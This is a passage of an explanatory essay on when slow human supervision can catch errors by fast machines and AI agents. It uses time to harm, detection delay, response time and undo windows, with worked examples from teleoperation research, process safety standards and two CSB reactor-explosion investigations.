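# Reversibility and time to harm as conditions for slow human supervision

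## The condition that slow supervision depends on

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and plant operators supervise automatic controllers. People have recently begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, call other services or send messages. The machine usually acts much faster than the person can check on it, understand what is happening and respond. Supervision is called slow when this is the case. A slow supervisor can still correct a fast machine's errors if there is time to notice and stop them before they do harm, or if somebody can reverse the effects afterwards.

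Lawmakers rely on such supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Yet Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. That power includes having enough time to act. Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have long calculated whether an operator would have enough time to answer an alarm before they rely on the operator to do so. The same calculation applies to a person who supervises an AI agent.

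### Sheridan's five functions

Much of the vocabulary of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, Sheridan (2021) compares a machine's supervisor to a manager who gives staff directives, leaves the details to them and receives summaries. He divides the supervisor's work into five successive functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

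When an error occurs, only some of these functions have a deadline. Planning and teaching come before the machine starts, so a supervisor can spend a week on them if the work can wait that long. Learning comes after the event and protects the next run. Monitoring and intervening take place while the machine is running, so a supervisor can be too late. A version of the list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing also takes time, since a person who has seen a warning light must still work out what it means.

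By the early 1980s, supervisory jobs had spread well beyond factories. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) reported that they existed in law enforcement and military command, and that the US Army alone had 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage.

### Moving and waiting

Research on supervisory control began with the problem of operating machinery in space from the ground. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives the round-trip time of a signal between the Earth and the Moon, by way of a relay satellite, as five to six seconds. An operator who moves a remote hand sees the result only after that delay. According to *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), some engineers had suspected that such a delay would make remote manipulation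 impossible.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had operators grasp a small block with a device that moved in two dimensions, under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. William Ferrell, Sheridan's doctoral student, then extended the work to more complex tasks with what he called a minimal manipulator, a rudimentary hand that could move in two directions and close its grip. Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a movement without seeing its result (an "open-loop" movement), stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again.

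This "move-and-wait" strategy made the effect of delay on completion time predictable. Ferrell needed only the length of the delay, plus the completion time and number of open-loop movements from trials without delay. To a first approximation, each wait adds one delay. If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and the operator has to wait six times, a delay of 3.2 seconds adds about 19 seconds, so the task takes about 29 seconds.

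Black checked the result on a more capable machine, an arm with six degrees of freedom that copied the operator's own arm and hand. He created a 3.5-second delay by running tape from the recording head of one video recorder to the playback head of another, 26.25 inches further along. He hung black drapes around the operator and played white noise into the headset so that the operator could not see or hear the arm directly. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, each at an easy and a difficult scale. Moving and waiting worked again, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay slowed the work most during final positioning, which demanded the most precision. Three subjects are few, but their results agree with Ferrell's on a quite different device.

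The strategy worked because the remote scene stood still. A block on a table does no harm while the operator waits to see where it is, whether the wait is three seconds or three hours. Other researchers studied tasks that do not allow such waiting. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, subjects steered a robot arm along a prescribed path under delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When subjects began to move and pause, the experimenters imposed a pace and a time limit to keep them from waiting for the picture to catch up. Tani (1980), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, studied a target that moves by itself and evaluated automatic compensation for the motion, which in effect gives the operator a still scene again.

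McCandlish's simulation included errors that the operator could not correct by waiting. The operator used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to lift a block and lower it into a hole. The run ended if the block hit the ground too hard or tipped over by 90 degrees. McCandlish supplied three automatic routines: one grasped and lifted the block, another searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and released it. The operator decided when to start each routine and could switch it off at any time. The routines helped when the task was hard to control directly, though they required more training, and they reduced the demands on the operator's attention more than they shortened the work. They ran at the remote site and handled events that happened too fast for the operator to respond to through the delayed picture, while the operator handled the rest.

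### Four times and two inequalities

Four quantities describe what Ferrell's operators had and what other supervisors may lack. Each is a length of time.

- Time to harm (H) runs from an error to the harm it causes if nobody intervenes. Process engineers use a close relative of it, process safety time.
- Detection delay (D) runs from the error to the first sign of it that reaches the supervisor.
- Response time (R) runs from that sign until the supervisor's action has taken effect on the process.
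- The undo window (U) is the time after the error during which somebody can still reverse its effects.

Suppose an irrigation controller in a greenhouse wrongly shuts a valve at eight on a hot morning. Without water, the seedlings will begin to wilt at noon, so H is four hours. Water can revive wilted seedlings until six in the evening, after which they die, so U is ten hours. A moisture sensor sends the grower a warning at nine, so D is one hour. She reads the message, drives over and opens the valve, and water reaches the roots at eleven. R is two hours, including the time the water takes to flow, because her response doesn't help the seedlings until the water reaches them. The available time was H minus D, or three hours, and she needed only two, so the seedlings did not wilt.

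Without the sensor, a neighbour notices the dry trays and telephones at one o'clock, so D is five hours. With the same two-hour response, water arrives at three. The seedlings have wilted by then, but they are well inside the undo window, so they recover, though they lose an afternoon's growth. If the neighbour telephones at five instead, water arrives at seven, after the seedlings have died.

The condition for slow supervision follows from these cases, and it has two parts:

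- The supervisor prevents the harm if D + R < H.
- The supervisor undoes the harm if D + R < U and the harm suffered in the meantime is tolerable.

An error is therefore reversible only up to a certain time. The valve, the plants and the repair were the same in the last two cases, and only the timing of the telephone call determined whether the error was reversible. Calling an action "reversible" without saying until when omits what a slow supervisor most needs to know. Repairing damage is also often slower than stopping its cause, so the response in the second inequality may take longer than the one in the first. Each inequality should therefore use the R for its own response.

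The clause about tolerable harm is needed because an error can do harm before it is reversed. Restoring electricity after ten minutes fixes a power cut in a kitchen, but in an operating theatre a patient may have died by then. The clause matters more for fast machines, which can repeat an error many times before anyone responds. If D + R is an hour, an AI agent that makes the same mistake once a second will make it 3,600 times, and the total harm may be serious even if each mistake is trivial.

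### Where supervision after the fact fails

The two inequalities divide harms into four kinds. In the table below, a harm is slow if H is longer than D + R and fast if H is shorter. A harm is reversible if the supervisor can meet the second part of the condition.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow harm | A baker's standing order for flour is too small. The stock runs down over weeks, and a larger order refills it. | A leak rots a roof beam over several years. Nobody can restore rotten wood, but a yearly inspection finds the damp first. |
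| Fast harm | Someone flips the wrong switch and the house goes dark at once. Flipping it back restores the light. | Someone knocks a vase off a shelf. It breaks on the floor about half a second later. |

The baker can order in time or restock afterwards. The owner of the roof can only prevent the damage, and so has to keep up the inspections. In the dark house, prevention is hopeless but repair is easy. Only the vase allows neither prevention nor repair. In general, supervision after the fact fails when D + R exceeds H and the supervisor also misses the undo window or cannot tolerate the interim harm. Otherwise, a person who arrives after the error can still prevent the harm or repair it.

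The cell a harm belongs in depends on the supervisor as much as on the process. Someone may catch the vase if they are standing next to the shelf, but not if they are in the next room. The beam moves from the slow row to the fast one if the owner stops inspecting the roof. Similarly, if a supervisor checks an AI agent's work every ten minutes on weekdays but not at all at weekends, some of the agent's slow errors become fast ones on Friday evening, even though the agent hasn't changed.

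When harm would be fast and irreversible, the supervisor must act beforehand. A person can permit each action at an approval gate, where the action waits for an answer, or install an automatic trip, which stops the process at a set limit without waiting for anyone. An approval gate puts the supervisor in the same situation as Ferrell's operators, because the process stands still while a person looks.

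### Tight and loose coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a similar distinction in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of failures in nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous systems. He called a system tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order and it has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Events in one part then quickly affect the next, and operators can recover only by means that the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, work can pause, and people can reorder the steps and often improvise substitutes. Perrow classed dams and power grids as tightly coupled and universities as loosely coupled.

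Tight coupling shortens H. It also tends to shorten U, because the system lacks the slack needed for recovery. Perrow's other dimension is complexity. He called interactions complex when parts of a system affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor readily understand. Complexity lengthens D and R, the supervisor's side of the inequality, because the signs are obscure and diagnosis is slow. Perrow held that systems with both features will have serious accidents from time to time however well people run them. The inequalities suggest that this happens because H is short in the same systems where D + R is long.

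Perrow, however, classified whole systems, while the two-part condition applies to one kind of action at a time. A university is loosely coupled, but a staff member can still send a confidential file to the wrong mailing list in a second. Someone who supervises an AI agent needs to assess each kind of action separately, because the same agent may draft a document and then delete a database.

### When there is time but no sign

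Even with enough time, an error may go uncorrected because it gives no sign. A controller that waters the seedlings with slightly too much fertiliser, for example, may leave them looking healthy until the harvest fails. D is then longer than both H and U, or infinite, and the inequality fails however much time the process allowed. D belongs in the sum because a supervisor who compares only R with H assumes that the error will be obvious.

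According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting and correcting errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. If an error is undetectable, D is endless. If the overseer sees the sign but misreads it, they never complete a response, so R is endless. R is also endless if the stop button is not connected to anything, even if the overseer presses it within a second. The inequalities hold only if the figures for D and R describe events that will occur. A supervisor has to establish this by trial, because a time written into a procedure does not show that anyone can meet it.

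Good planning and teaching can prevent the errors that somebody foresaw, without anyone having to react in time. The condition concerns the remaining errors, for which monitoring and intervention are the only functions left. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which can work with aggregate data over days or weeks and leads people to retrain or redesign the system. A weekly review of the second kind can be worth having even when it comes too late for the case at hand, because it can prevent later errors of the same type. It cannot rescue someone whom the first error has already harmed irreversibly, and an organisation is wrong to count this learning as an intervention that protects that person.

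### Whether anything is reversible

A more basic objection to the second part of the condition is that, strictly, nothing is reversible. In physics a process is reversible only if both the system and its surroundings can return exactly to their earlier state, and no real process meets that standard. Even the revived seedlings are a little smaller than they would have been, and the grower has lost part of her day. If "reversible" means that no trace remains, nothing belongs in the left-hand column of the table.

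The objection is correct about the strict sense of reversibility, but that sense is useless for choosing a form of supervision because it puts flipping a light switch and breaking a vase in the same class. Supervisors need a relative sense, in which an effect is reversible for a given person, with given resources and until a given deadline, if that person can restore the features of the earlier state that matter. Breaking an ordinary window pane is reversible for a householder who can pay a glazier, but breaking a medieval stained-glass window is not reversible for anybody. An administrator with a backup can recover a deleted file that its owner cannot. Any difference that remains counts as harm suffered in the meantime, and the supervisor has to judge whether it is tolerable. If the lost thing cannot be brought back and someone offers a substitute, such as a refund, the remedy is compensation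 rather than restoration.

The relative sense has its own weakness, because someone must decide which features matter. A supervisor may count an error as undone once the records are corrected, even though the person it affected remembers a week of worry. The people harmed are usually better placed to judge which features matter than the people who run the machine.

The resources for reversing actions are also limited. Suppose a clerk can reverse one wrong entry in five minutes, and an AI agent makes 10,000 of them overnight. Reversing them all would take the clerk more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks. If each entry can be undone only within a month, most will become permanent, even though the clerk could have reversed any one of them in time.

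## Estimating how long an error takes to cause harm

A supervisor applying the two-part condition needs an estimate of H, the time to harm. Two international standards define its engineering counterpart, process safety time. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, the second edition defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety instrumented function does not act. A safety instrumented function is an automatic trip made up of a sensor, a logic unit and a device such as a valve. The standard describes process safety time as a property of the process only. The same is true of H, so it does not increase when the supervisor is slow.

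A hazardous event, such as a burst pipe, usually happens shortly before the harm, such as an injury from the escaping gas. Process safety time is therefore a slightly cautious substitute for H.

The definitions in IEC 61508 end the period at different moments. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, cites part 2 of the standard for a definition in which the period ends with the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes part 4, in which the period ends when the preventive action must be complete. The two moments differ when a process responds slowly. Suppose a vessel will burst after 30 minutes, and cooling water needs five minutes to bring the temperature under control. The operator must then open the water valve by minute 25. An engineer needs to count those five minutes exactly once, either in the response time R, as the greenhouse grower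 did with the time the water took to reach the roots, or by ending the period at minute 25.

### Failure or alarm

All of these definitions start the clock at the failure, but many engineers start it at the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the IEC 61511 definition but then calculate process safety time from the alarm setting. A note from the British Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) also starts later, at the point where the trip acts, because the time of the initiating event may be unknown. When a pipe clogs slowly, for example, the failure has no clear starting time.

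H is measured from the failure, so the time available after the alarm is H minus D. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), an issue of a refining magazine, separates them by defining process safety time as the time to trip plus the available response time. Ambiguity about when the clock starts has led some engineers to avoid the term. The speakers on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* say it worked so badly that they had to replace it with another measure.

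Someone who confuses the process safety time with the time left after an alarm will usually overstate how long a person has to respond. Suppose a cooling pump fails at noon, the high-temperature alarm sounds at 12:20 and the vessel bursts at 12:30. An operator who needs 14 minutes to respond has only ten after the alarm, so the response comes four minutes late. Comparing the 14 minutes with the full process safety time of 30 minutes would hide this problem. The response would even satisfy the rule of thumb that InstMC discusses for automatic trips, which is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time.

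The opposite mistake is to subtract D from a figure that already starts at the alarm. This understates the time the supervisor has to respond and may lead an organisation to reject an arrangement that would have worked. Anyone given a process safety time should ask which event it is measured from.

### Akintoye and Harrow's method

Akintoye and Harrow, two engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, describe how to calculate the time from the alarm to the hazardous event.

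1. Choose the process variable most closely associated with the hazardous event. For a vessel that may burst, this is the pressure inside it.
2. Find the value at which the event happens, or after which nobody can reliably prevent it. This value is often uncertain, so they use the design limit of the equipment instead.
3. Subtract the alarm setting from that value and divide by the rate at which the variable changes. They estimate the rate from the flow of mass or energy through the system.
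4. Simulate the failure with a dynamic model of the plant and correct the estimate, because real rates seldom stay constant.

The third step can be written as a formula:

time from alarm to hazard = (hazardous value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

The variable needs to be chosen with care, because one that is easy to measure may not be the one that reaches a dangerous value. The refinery project in PTQ dealt with a loss of the spray water that cools steam on its way into older pipes. The hazard was that the pipe wall would exceed its design temperature of 280°C and lose strength, so the engineers simulated the temperature of the wall as well as that of the steam.

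Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to a column that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons. The column normally runs at 0.6 barg (0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure), its alarm is at 0.9 barg, and its maximum allowable pressure is 5.3 barg. If we assume, for illustration, that the pressure rises by 0.4 bar a minute once a valve at the top of the column shuts, it would reach the alarm level in 45 seconds and the maximum (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.4 = 11 minutes later. D would therefore be 45 seconds and H would be 11 minutes and 45 seconds, which leaves the operator 11 minutes.

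They simulated two other failures. In one, a valve cut off the refrigerant to a condenser and the gas leaving a compressor grew too hot. In the other, the feed to the column stopped while a level sensor failed, so the liquid at the bottom drained through a fully open valve. The table gives their settings for all three failures. Its last column shows how much of the distance from the normal value to the limit has been covered when the alarm sounds.

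| Variable | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Used up before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column pressure | 0.6 barg | 0.9 barg | 5.3 barg | 6% |
| Compressor discharge temperature | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C | 31% |
| Liquid level in the column | 33% | 20% | 5% | 46% |

If the rate is constant, these percentages are also the share of H that passes before the alarm. Measuring the operator's available time from the failure instead of the alarm makes little difference for the column pressure, but for the liquid level it gives nearly twice the time the operator really has.

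In all three simulations, the time from alarm to limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance sets as the minimum for an operator's response to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a layer of protection. The alarms could still tell operators what was happening, but automatic trips would have to prevent the hazardous event. An engineer who listed the protections without calculating the time might have wrongly included all three alarms. This omission is apparently common. Barnard and Creel (2015), in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, observe that engineers often put off estimating the process safety time, even though a protection is ineffective if it acts too late.

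### Hazards that accelerate

Dividing the remaining distance by the current rate works for a tank filling at a steady rate, but it overestimates the time left when the hazard speeds itself up, as some chemical reactions do. A reaction that gives off heat warms the mixture, which makes it react faster and give off heat faster. Cooling normally removes the heat. If the cooling fails, the reaction may run away, with temperature and pressure rising faster and faster until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

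Safety chemists estimate how long this takes with a quantity called the time to maximum rate. It is the time from the loss of cooling until the reaction is releasing heat at its fastest, on the assumption that no heat escapes. Prach and Zhao, in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, give it as

time to maximum rate = c R T² / (q E)

where:

- c is the specific heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the mixture by one kelvin.
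- R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. It has nothing to do with the response time R.
- T is the temperature at the start, in kelvins.
- q is the heat that one kilogram of the mixture gives off at that temperature, in watts.
- E is the activation energy, in joules per mole. The higher it is, the more steeply the reaction speeds up as it warms.

In the formula, R T² / E is roughly the number of degrees of warming that makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast, and q / c is the rate at which the mixture warms at the start. Dividing the degrees by the starting rate gives the time to maximum rate.

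A mixture with a heat capacity of 1.8 kJ/kg K and an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol gives off 10 W/kg at 400 K (127°C). R T² / E is 13.3 degrees, and the mixture starts to warm by a third of a degree a minute, so the time to maximum rate is about 40 minutes. If the same mixture gives off only 0.28 W/kg, the time is about 24 hours. A tonne of it then produces 280 watts, less than a small room heater, but will run away within a day if the heat cannot escape.

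In the 40-minute case, suppose the vessel fails when the mixture has warmed by 100 degrees. An engineer who assumed the mixture would keep warming at its starting rate would expect failure after 300 minutes. The vessel actually fails after about 40 minutes, so the engineer's estimate is more than seven times too long.

Acceleration also makes the early signs weak. With the same figures, the mixture is only 9 degrees warmer after 20 minutes, 18 degrees after 30 and 28 degrees after 35. An alarm set to sound at a rise of 28 degrees leaves five minutes, and lowering it to 9 degrees would leave 20. When a hazard accelerates, a small reduction in the alarm threshold therefore gains a lot of time.

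The formula ignores escaping heat and the depletion of reactants, both of which slow a real runaway, so it tends to err on the side of caution by underestimating the time. It also covers only the reaction that the chemist put into it. If another reaction begins at a higher temperature, the true time may be much shorter than the estimate.

### Rating a runaway by the time left to act

Francis Stoessel, a Swiss specialist in the safety of chemical reactions, uses the time to maximum rate to judge how likely a runaway reaction is. In his lecture *Thermal Process Safety* (2020), he rates the probability as low if that time is 24 hours or more, medium if it is between 8 and 24 hours, and high if it is 8 hours or less. He rates severity separately, by how far the temperature would rise.

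Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* explains that nobody has a direct quantitative measure of the probability of a runaway, so assessors look at the chances of avoiding one. They judge those chances by the time available, because staff can find the fault, repair the cooling or bring in another supply in a day, but probably not in half an hour. The criteria therefore rate the chance that staff will regain control once the cooling has failed. They are little guide to how often it will fail, which depends on the pumps, valves and maintenance.

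Stoessel developed this approach partly because chemists and plant managers did not understand one another. A typical safety report before 1992 might have stated that a decomposition with an energy of 500 J/g releases 10 W/kg at 150°C. A manager could not tell from these figures whether the process was dangerous or whether there would be time to call someone. Stoessel translated them into a statement that the reaction can raise the temperature by 250°C and lead to a severe explosion in less than an hour.

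The 24-hour limit does not suit every process, because a hazard that takes a week to develop is slow for a batch that lasts an afternoon but fast for a drum that nobody will check for two months. *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) uses 24 hours for short operations but also describes a limit of four times the duration of the process. For drums stored for 60 days, this limit is 240 days.

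### Two reactor explosions

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has reconstructed two runaway reactions in enough detail to show how much time people had. One destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, on December 19, 2007, while it was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the operator heated the ingredients until the reaction produced enough heat to sustain itself. At about 182°C, the operator most likely started the cooling as usual, but the temperature kept rising.

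At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the two owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to return to the site. One of them went to the control room and then to the reactor, where he told an employee that he thought there would be a fire and motioned people to get away. He went back to the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed that owner and three employees and injured 32 people.

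The ten minutes are counted from the telephone call. The cooling must have failed earlier, but CSB does not establish when, so H was longer than ten minutes by an unknown amount. The owners had less than ten minutes to act because they first had to travel to the site.

Laboratory tests showed why the reactor failed so quickly. The intended reaction took place at about 177°C. Above 199°C, only 17 degrees hotter than the temperature at which the operator normally started the cooling, the sodium in the mixture began to react with the solvent. In the tests, this second reaction raised the temperature by about 1,300°C a minute and burst the test containers. According to CSB, once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size at the reactor's existing setting of 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) would probably not have saved the reactor. A setting of 75 psig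 would probably have released the pressure during the intended reaction and prevented the second one. Any useful action therefore had to come before the second reaction began, and a calculation based only on the intended reaction would have missed that deadline.

The other explosion occurred on November 12, 2024, at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring. It killed two employees and seriously injured three. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) gives a more complete timeline than the T2 investigation, because it includes the failure that started the runaway:

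| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 pm | A vent valve fails in the closed position. Pressure rises above its setting of 12 psig. |
| 2:47 to 2:48 pm | Temperature passes its setting. The control system shuts off the steam and turns on the cooling water. |
| 2:52 pm | The reactor's icon on the control-room screen turns red. |
| 2:54 pm | A technician tries to open the valve with a wrench and fails. The emergency relief system opens. |
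| 2:55 pm | Pressure passes the safe limit of 75 psig. |
| 2:57:41 pm | The reactor bursts. The highest recorded pressure is 237 psig. |

H was about 18 minutes, measured from the failure, but only about five of those minutes remained when the icon turned red. The operators had noticed the unusual readings before then, so they had somewhat more than five minutes to respond, but less than 18. When the technician reached the valve, it would not move, so that response would never have been completed.

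The pressures also show that assuming a constant rate can overestimate the time left. Between 2:39 and 2:55 the pressure rose from 12 to 75 psig, an average of about 4 psi a minute. At that rate it would have taken another 40 minutes to reach 237 psig, but it took less than three.

Plant procedures required staff to leave the building if the reactor passed its safe limits. Leaving takes much less time than repairing a valve, but CSB found that operators did not fully understand the danger because their training was inadequate, and they stayed to look for the fault. The plant also had no alarm for the safe limits. Managers did not know that the sugar ingredient could decompose in this way, just as the owners of T2 did not recognise the danger of a runaway. A hazard has to be identified before anyone can soundly calculate its time to harm, and neither plant had done this.

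### Four shapes of harm from AI agents

Like faults in a physical process, an AI agent's errors take time to cause harm, and how the harm develops determines how to calculate H. Most cases follow one of four patterns.

Immediate harm occurs within seconds of the tool call (a single request by the agent to one of its tools). For example, an agent that shuts down the wrong server cuts off the server's users almost at once. H is the time between the call and its effect. The supervisor only needs to establish that the harm is immediate, not whether H is a tenth of a second or three seconds, because a person cannot notice the error and respond in either time.

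Some errors cause harm only when a later event occurs. Suppose an agent that keeps a school's calendar enters the wrong date for an examination. The harm occurs on the day of the real examination, when the pupils stay at home. H is three weeks if the agent makes the error three weeks before that day, but less than a day if it makes the error the evening before. The supervisor should use the shortest interval that the agent's work allows, unless a rule forbids late changes. Even three weeks do not help if nobody notices the error until the pupils are absent.

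Steadily accumulating harm consists of many small losses at a roughly constant rate. The total is

loss = rate of action × (D + R) × loss per action

The rate includes only faulty actions. Suppose an agent that prints address labels for a warehouse starts putting the wrong postcode on 120 labels an hour, and each wrong label costs $3 to correct. If the first complaint arrives after two hours (D) and the supervisor stops the printing half an hour later (R), the loss is 120 × 2.5 × $3, or $900.

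No single label marks the point at which harm occurs, so someone has to decide how much loss is tolerable. If the warehouse's tolerable loss is $1,800 and the errors cost $360 an hour, H is $1,800 ÷ $360, or five hours. This is the same calculation as for the xylene column, with the tolerable loss in place of the pressure limit and the hourly loss in place of the rise in pressure. If an alarm sounds when losses reach $600, the available time is ($1,800 − $600) ÷ $360, or three hours and 20 minutes.

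The rate must include every copy of the agent that can make the same mistake. If the warehouse runs 20 copies with the same faulty instruction, H falls from five hours to 15 minutes. Large losses per action also shorten H, and in fast financial markets the two can combine, as happened in 2012 when faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

Self-spreading harm grows because each error causes more errors. Suppose several thousand agents read and write a shared set of notes, and one of them records a false instruction. Other agents follow it and copy it into their own notes, so the number of affected notes doubles every ten minutes. There are 64 affected notes after one hour and 1,024 after an hour and 40 minutes. If an alarm sounds at 64 and the damage becomes intolerable at 1,024, the supervisor has 40 minutes. Someone who looked at the first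 hour and assumed a constant rate of about one note a minute would expect to have around 15 hours.

This is roughly like the runaway reaction, with a doubling time in place of the time to maximum rate. A reaction slows as it uses up its ingredients, and a false instruction stops spreading when there are no more notes to corrupt, but these limits may come far too late to help. If self-spreading harm doubles every ten minutes, responding ten minutes earlier halves the damage, whereas for harm that accumulates steadily, it prevents only ten minutes' worth of loss.

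One error can cause several harms at different times. The wrongly shut-down server inconveniences its users immediately, and if it also sends out a daily list of medicines to deliver, a more serious harm follows the next morning. The supervisor can't prevent the inconvenience but may still have hours to prevent the missed deliveries. It makes sense to estimate H separately for each harm, because the supervisor can sometimes prevent the worst one even after the first has occurred.

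### Estimating without a physical model

Akintoye and Harrow could check their arithmetic against a simulation because engineers know how gases and liquids behave. Nobody has an equivalent model of what an AI agent will do after it makes a mistake. Parts of the surrounding process are still predictable, such as a warehouse van's fixed departure time or a service's limit on requests per minute. A supervisor can estimate the rest from logs, rehearsals and worst-case assumptions.

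Logs record when the agent made each tool call and often when it took effect. They give the rate of action for the accumulation formula, but an average rate can be misleading. Suppose an agent usually changes four records a minute and changed 90 in its busiest minute. If the organisation can tolerate at most 900 wrong changes, H is 225 minutes at the usual rate and ten minutes at the highest. The supervisor should plan for ten minutes, because an agent that has gone wrong may well be working at its fastest, for example by repeating a failed step.

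Logs of successful work contain little information about failures. The Louisville plant had made the same product since at least 2012 and, according to the CSB, had made it in the same reactor without trouble at least four times in the month before the explosion. The vent valve worked during those batches, so they could not show how quickly the process would become dangerous with the valve stuck shut.

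A supervisor can get some of the missing information from a rehearsal. The supervisor puts a deliberate error into a copy of the system, where it can do no damage, and measures how long it takes to reach the point at which real harm would begin. Akintoye and Harrow did this when they closed a valve in their model and watched the pressure. In their liquid-level scenario, they made the feed and the level sensor fail together. A rehearsal with an AI agent should likewise include a case in which the usual warning does not appear.

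A rehearsal can be too small to be realistic. One of the owners of T2 ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor before the company built its plant. The first full-scale batch gave off heat that he had not expected, because a larger vessel has less surface area per litre through which to lose heat. Similarly, a supervisor may learn nothing about 200 agents and a million records from a test with one agent and 50 records, especially if the harm spreads by itself. T2 later increased its batch size by a third. Similar changes to an agent's model, permissions, speed or number of copies can shorten H, so the supervisor should repeat the estimate after any of them.

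A supervisor who cannot estimate the time to harm from logs or rehearsals has to assume the worst case that the agent's permissions allow. Safety chemists do the same when they assume that a reactor has lost all cooling and that no heat escapes. For an AI agent, this means assuming that every action is wrong, that the agent works at the highest rate its tools accept, and that harm begins at the earliest possible moment. If the supervisor cannot rule out immediate harm, they should plan as if H were zero.

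Estimating from the worst case can make almost any agent look too dangerous to supervise. An agent with permission to edit a database could corrupt all of it in a minute, even if it has only ever corrected spelling. But people can limit the worst case by changing the agent's permissions. If the agent can edit no more than 30 records an hour and the organisation can tolerate 120 wrong ones, the time to harm is at least four hours whatever the agent does, provided that the limit holds and the errors do not spread.

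## Estimating how long the supervisor takes to respond

The supervisor's response time, R, has to be shorter than the available time. Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's response into four steps: detecting the problem, understanding its nature and extent, deciding what to do, and acting. R also includes the time the process takes to respond to the operator's action.

Alarm engineers often use "response time" to mean the time available to the operator rather than the time the operator takes. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, for example, defines it as the time between an alarm and the moment when action is required. If a plant's records give an alarm a response time of 30 minutes, that could be how long the operator has to act or how long the operator takes, so readers should check which is meant.

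### The steps of one response

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to assign deliveries to vans. A dispatcher supervises the agent while answering customers' calls. The agent finishes each plan 45 minutes before the warehouse starts loading, and a separate program checks the plan 15 minutes later. If the plan assigns a van more furniture than it can carry, the program notifies the dispatcher. H is 45 minutes and D is 15, so she has 30 minutes to respond. The table gives illustrative times for two of her responses.

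| Step | What happens | Ordinary day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | She finishes a call and notices the notification. | 3 min | 25 min |
| Understand | She opens the plan and finds out which deliveries are wrong. | 3 min | 15 min |
| Decide | She chooses between correcting the plan and stopping the agent. | 1 min | 8 min |
| Act | She logs in and gives the command. | 1 min | 4 min |
| Process obeys | The screens in the warehouse load the new plan. | 2 min | 8 min |
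| Total | | 10 min | 60 min |

On the busy day, detection is the longest step because the supervisor has other work. Someone who did nothing but watch the agent might notice the notification within seconds, but would still need several minutes for the other steps.

Procedures and staffing can also lengthen a response. Foord reports in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* that, in the first Channel Tunnel fire, the operator's written instructions began with a check that the alarm was not false. This contributed to a significant delay before the train driver learned of the fire. There were also too few operators to carry out all the steps in time, because managers had set staffing levels for normal operation.

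It is easy to forget to count the time a command takes to take effect. Foord describes a power station where a low-temperature trip relied on a motor-driven valve that took many minutes to close, although the pipe could become dangerously cold within seconds. A command to stop an AI agent can also take effect too slowly if it only prevents the agent from starting new tasks, because the tasks already under way will continue.

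*Modeling operators' emergency response time for chemical processing operations* breaks the response into steps and estimates that operators respond roughly a third faster in an emergency than they normally do. But a supervisor can start to hurry only after noticing the notification.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose the dispatcher's records show that half of her responses take less than ten minutes and 95% take less than an hour. The median is well within the 30 minutes she has, but we also need the shape of the distribution to find out how often she would be late.

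Response times cannot be less than zero, but a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, often describes such data reasonably well. With a median of 10 minutes and a 95th percentile of 60, its spread is

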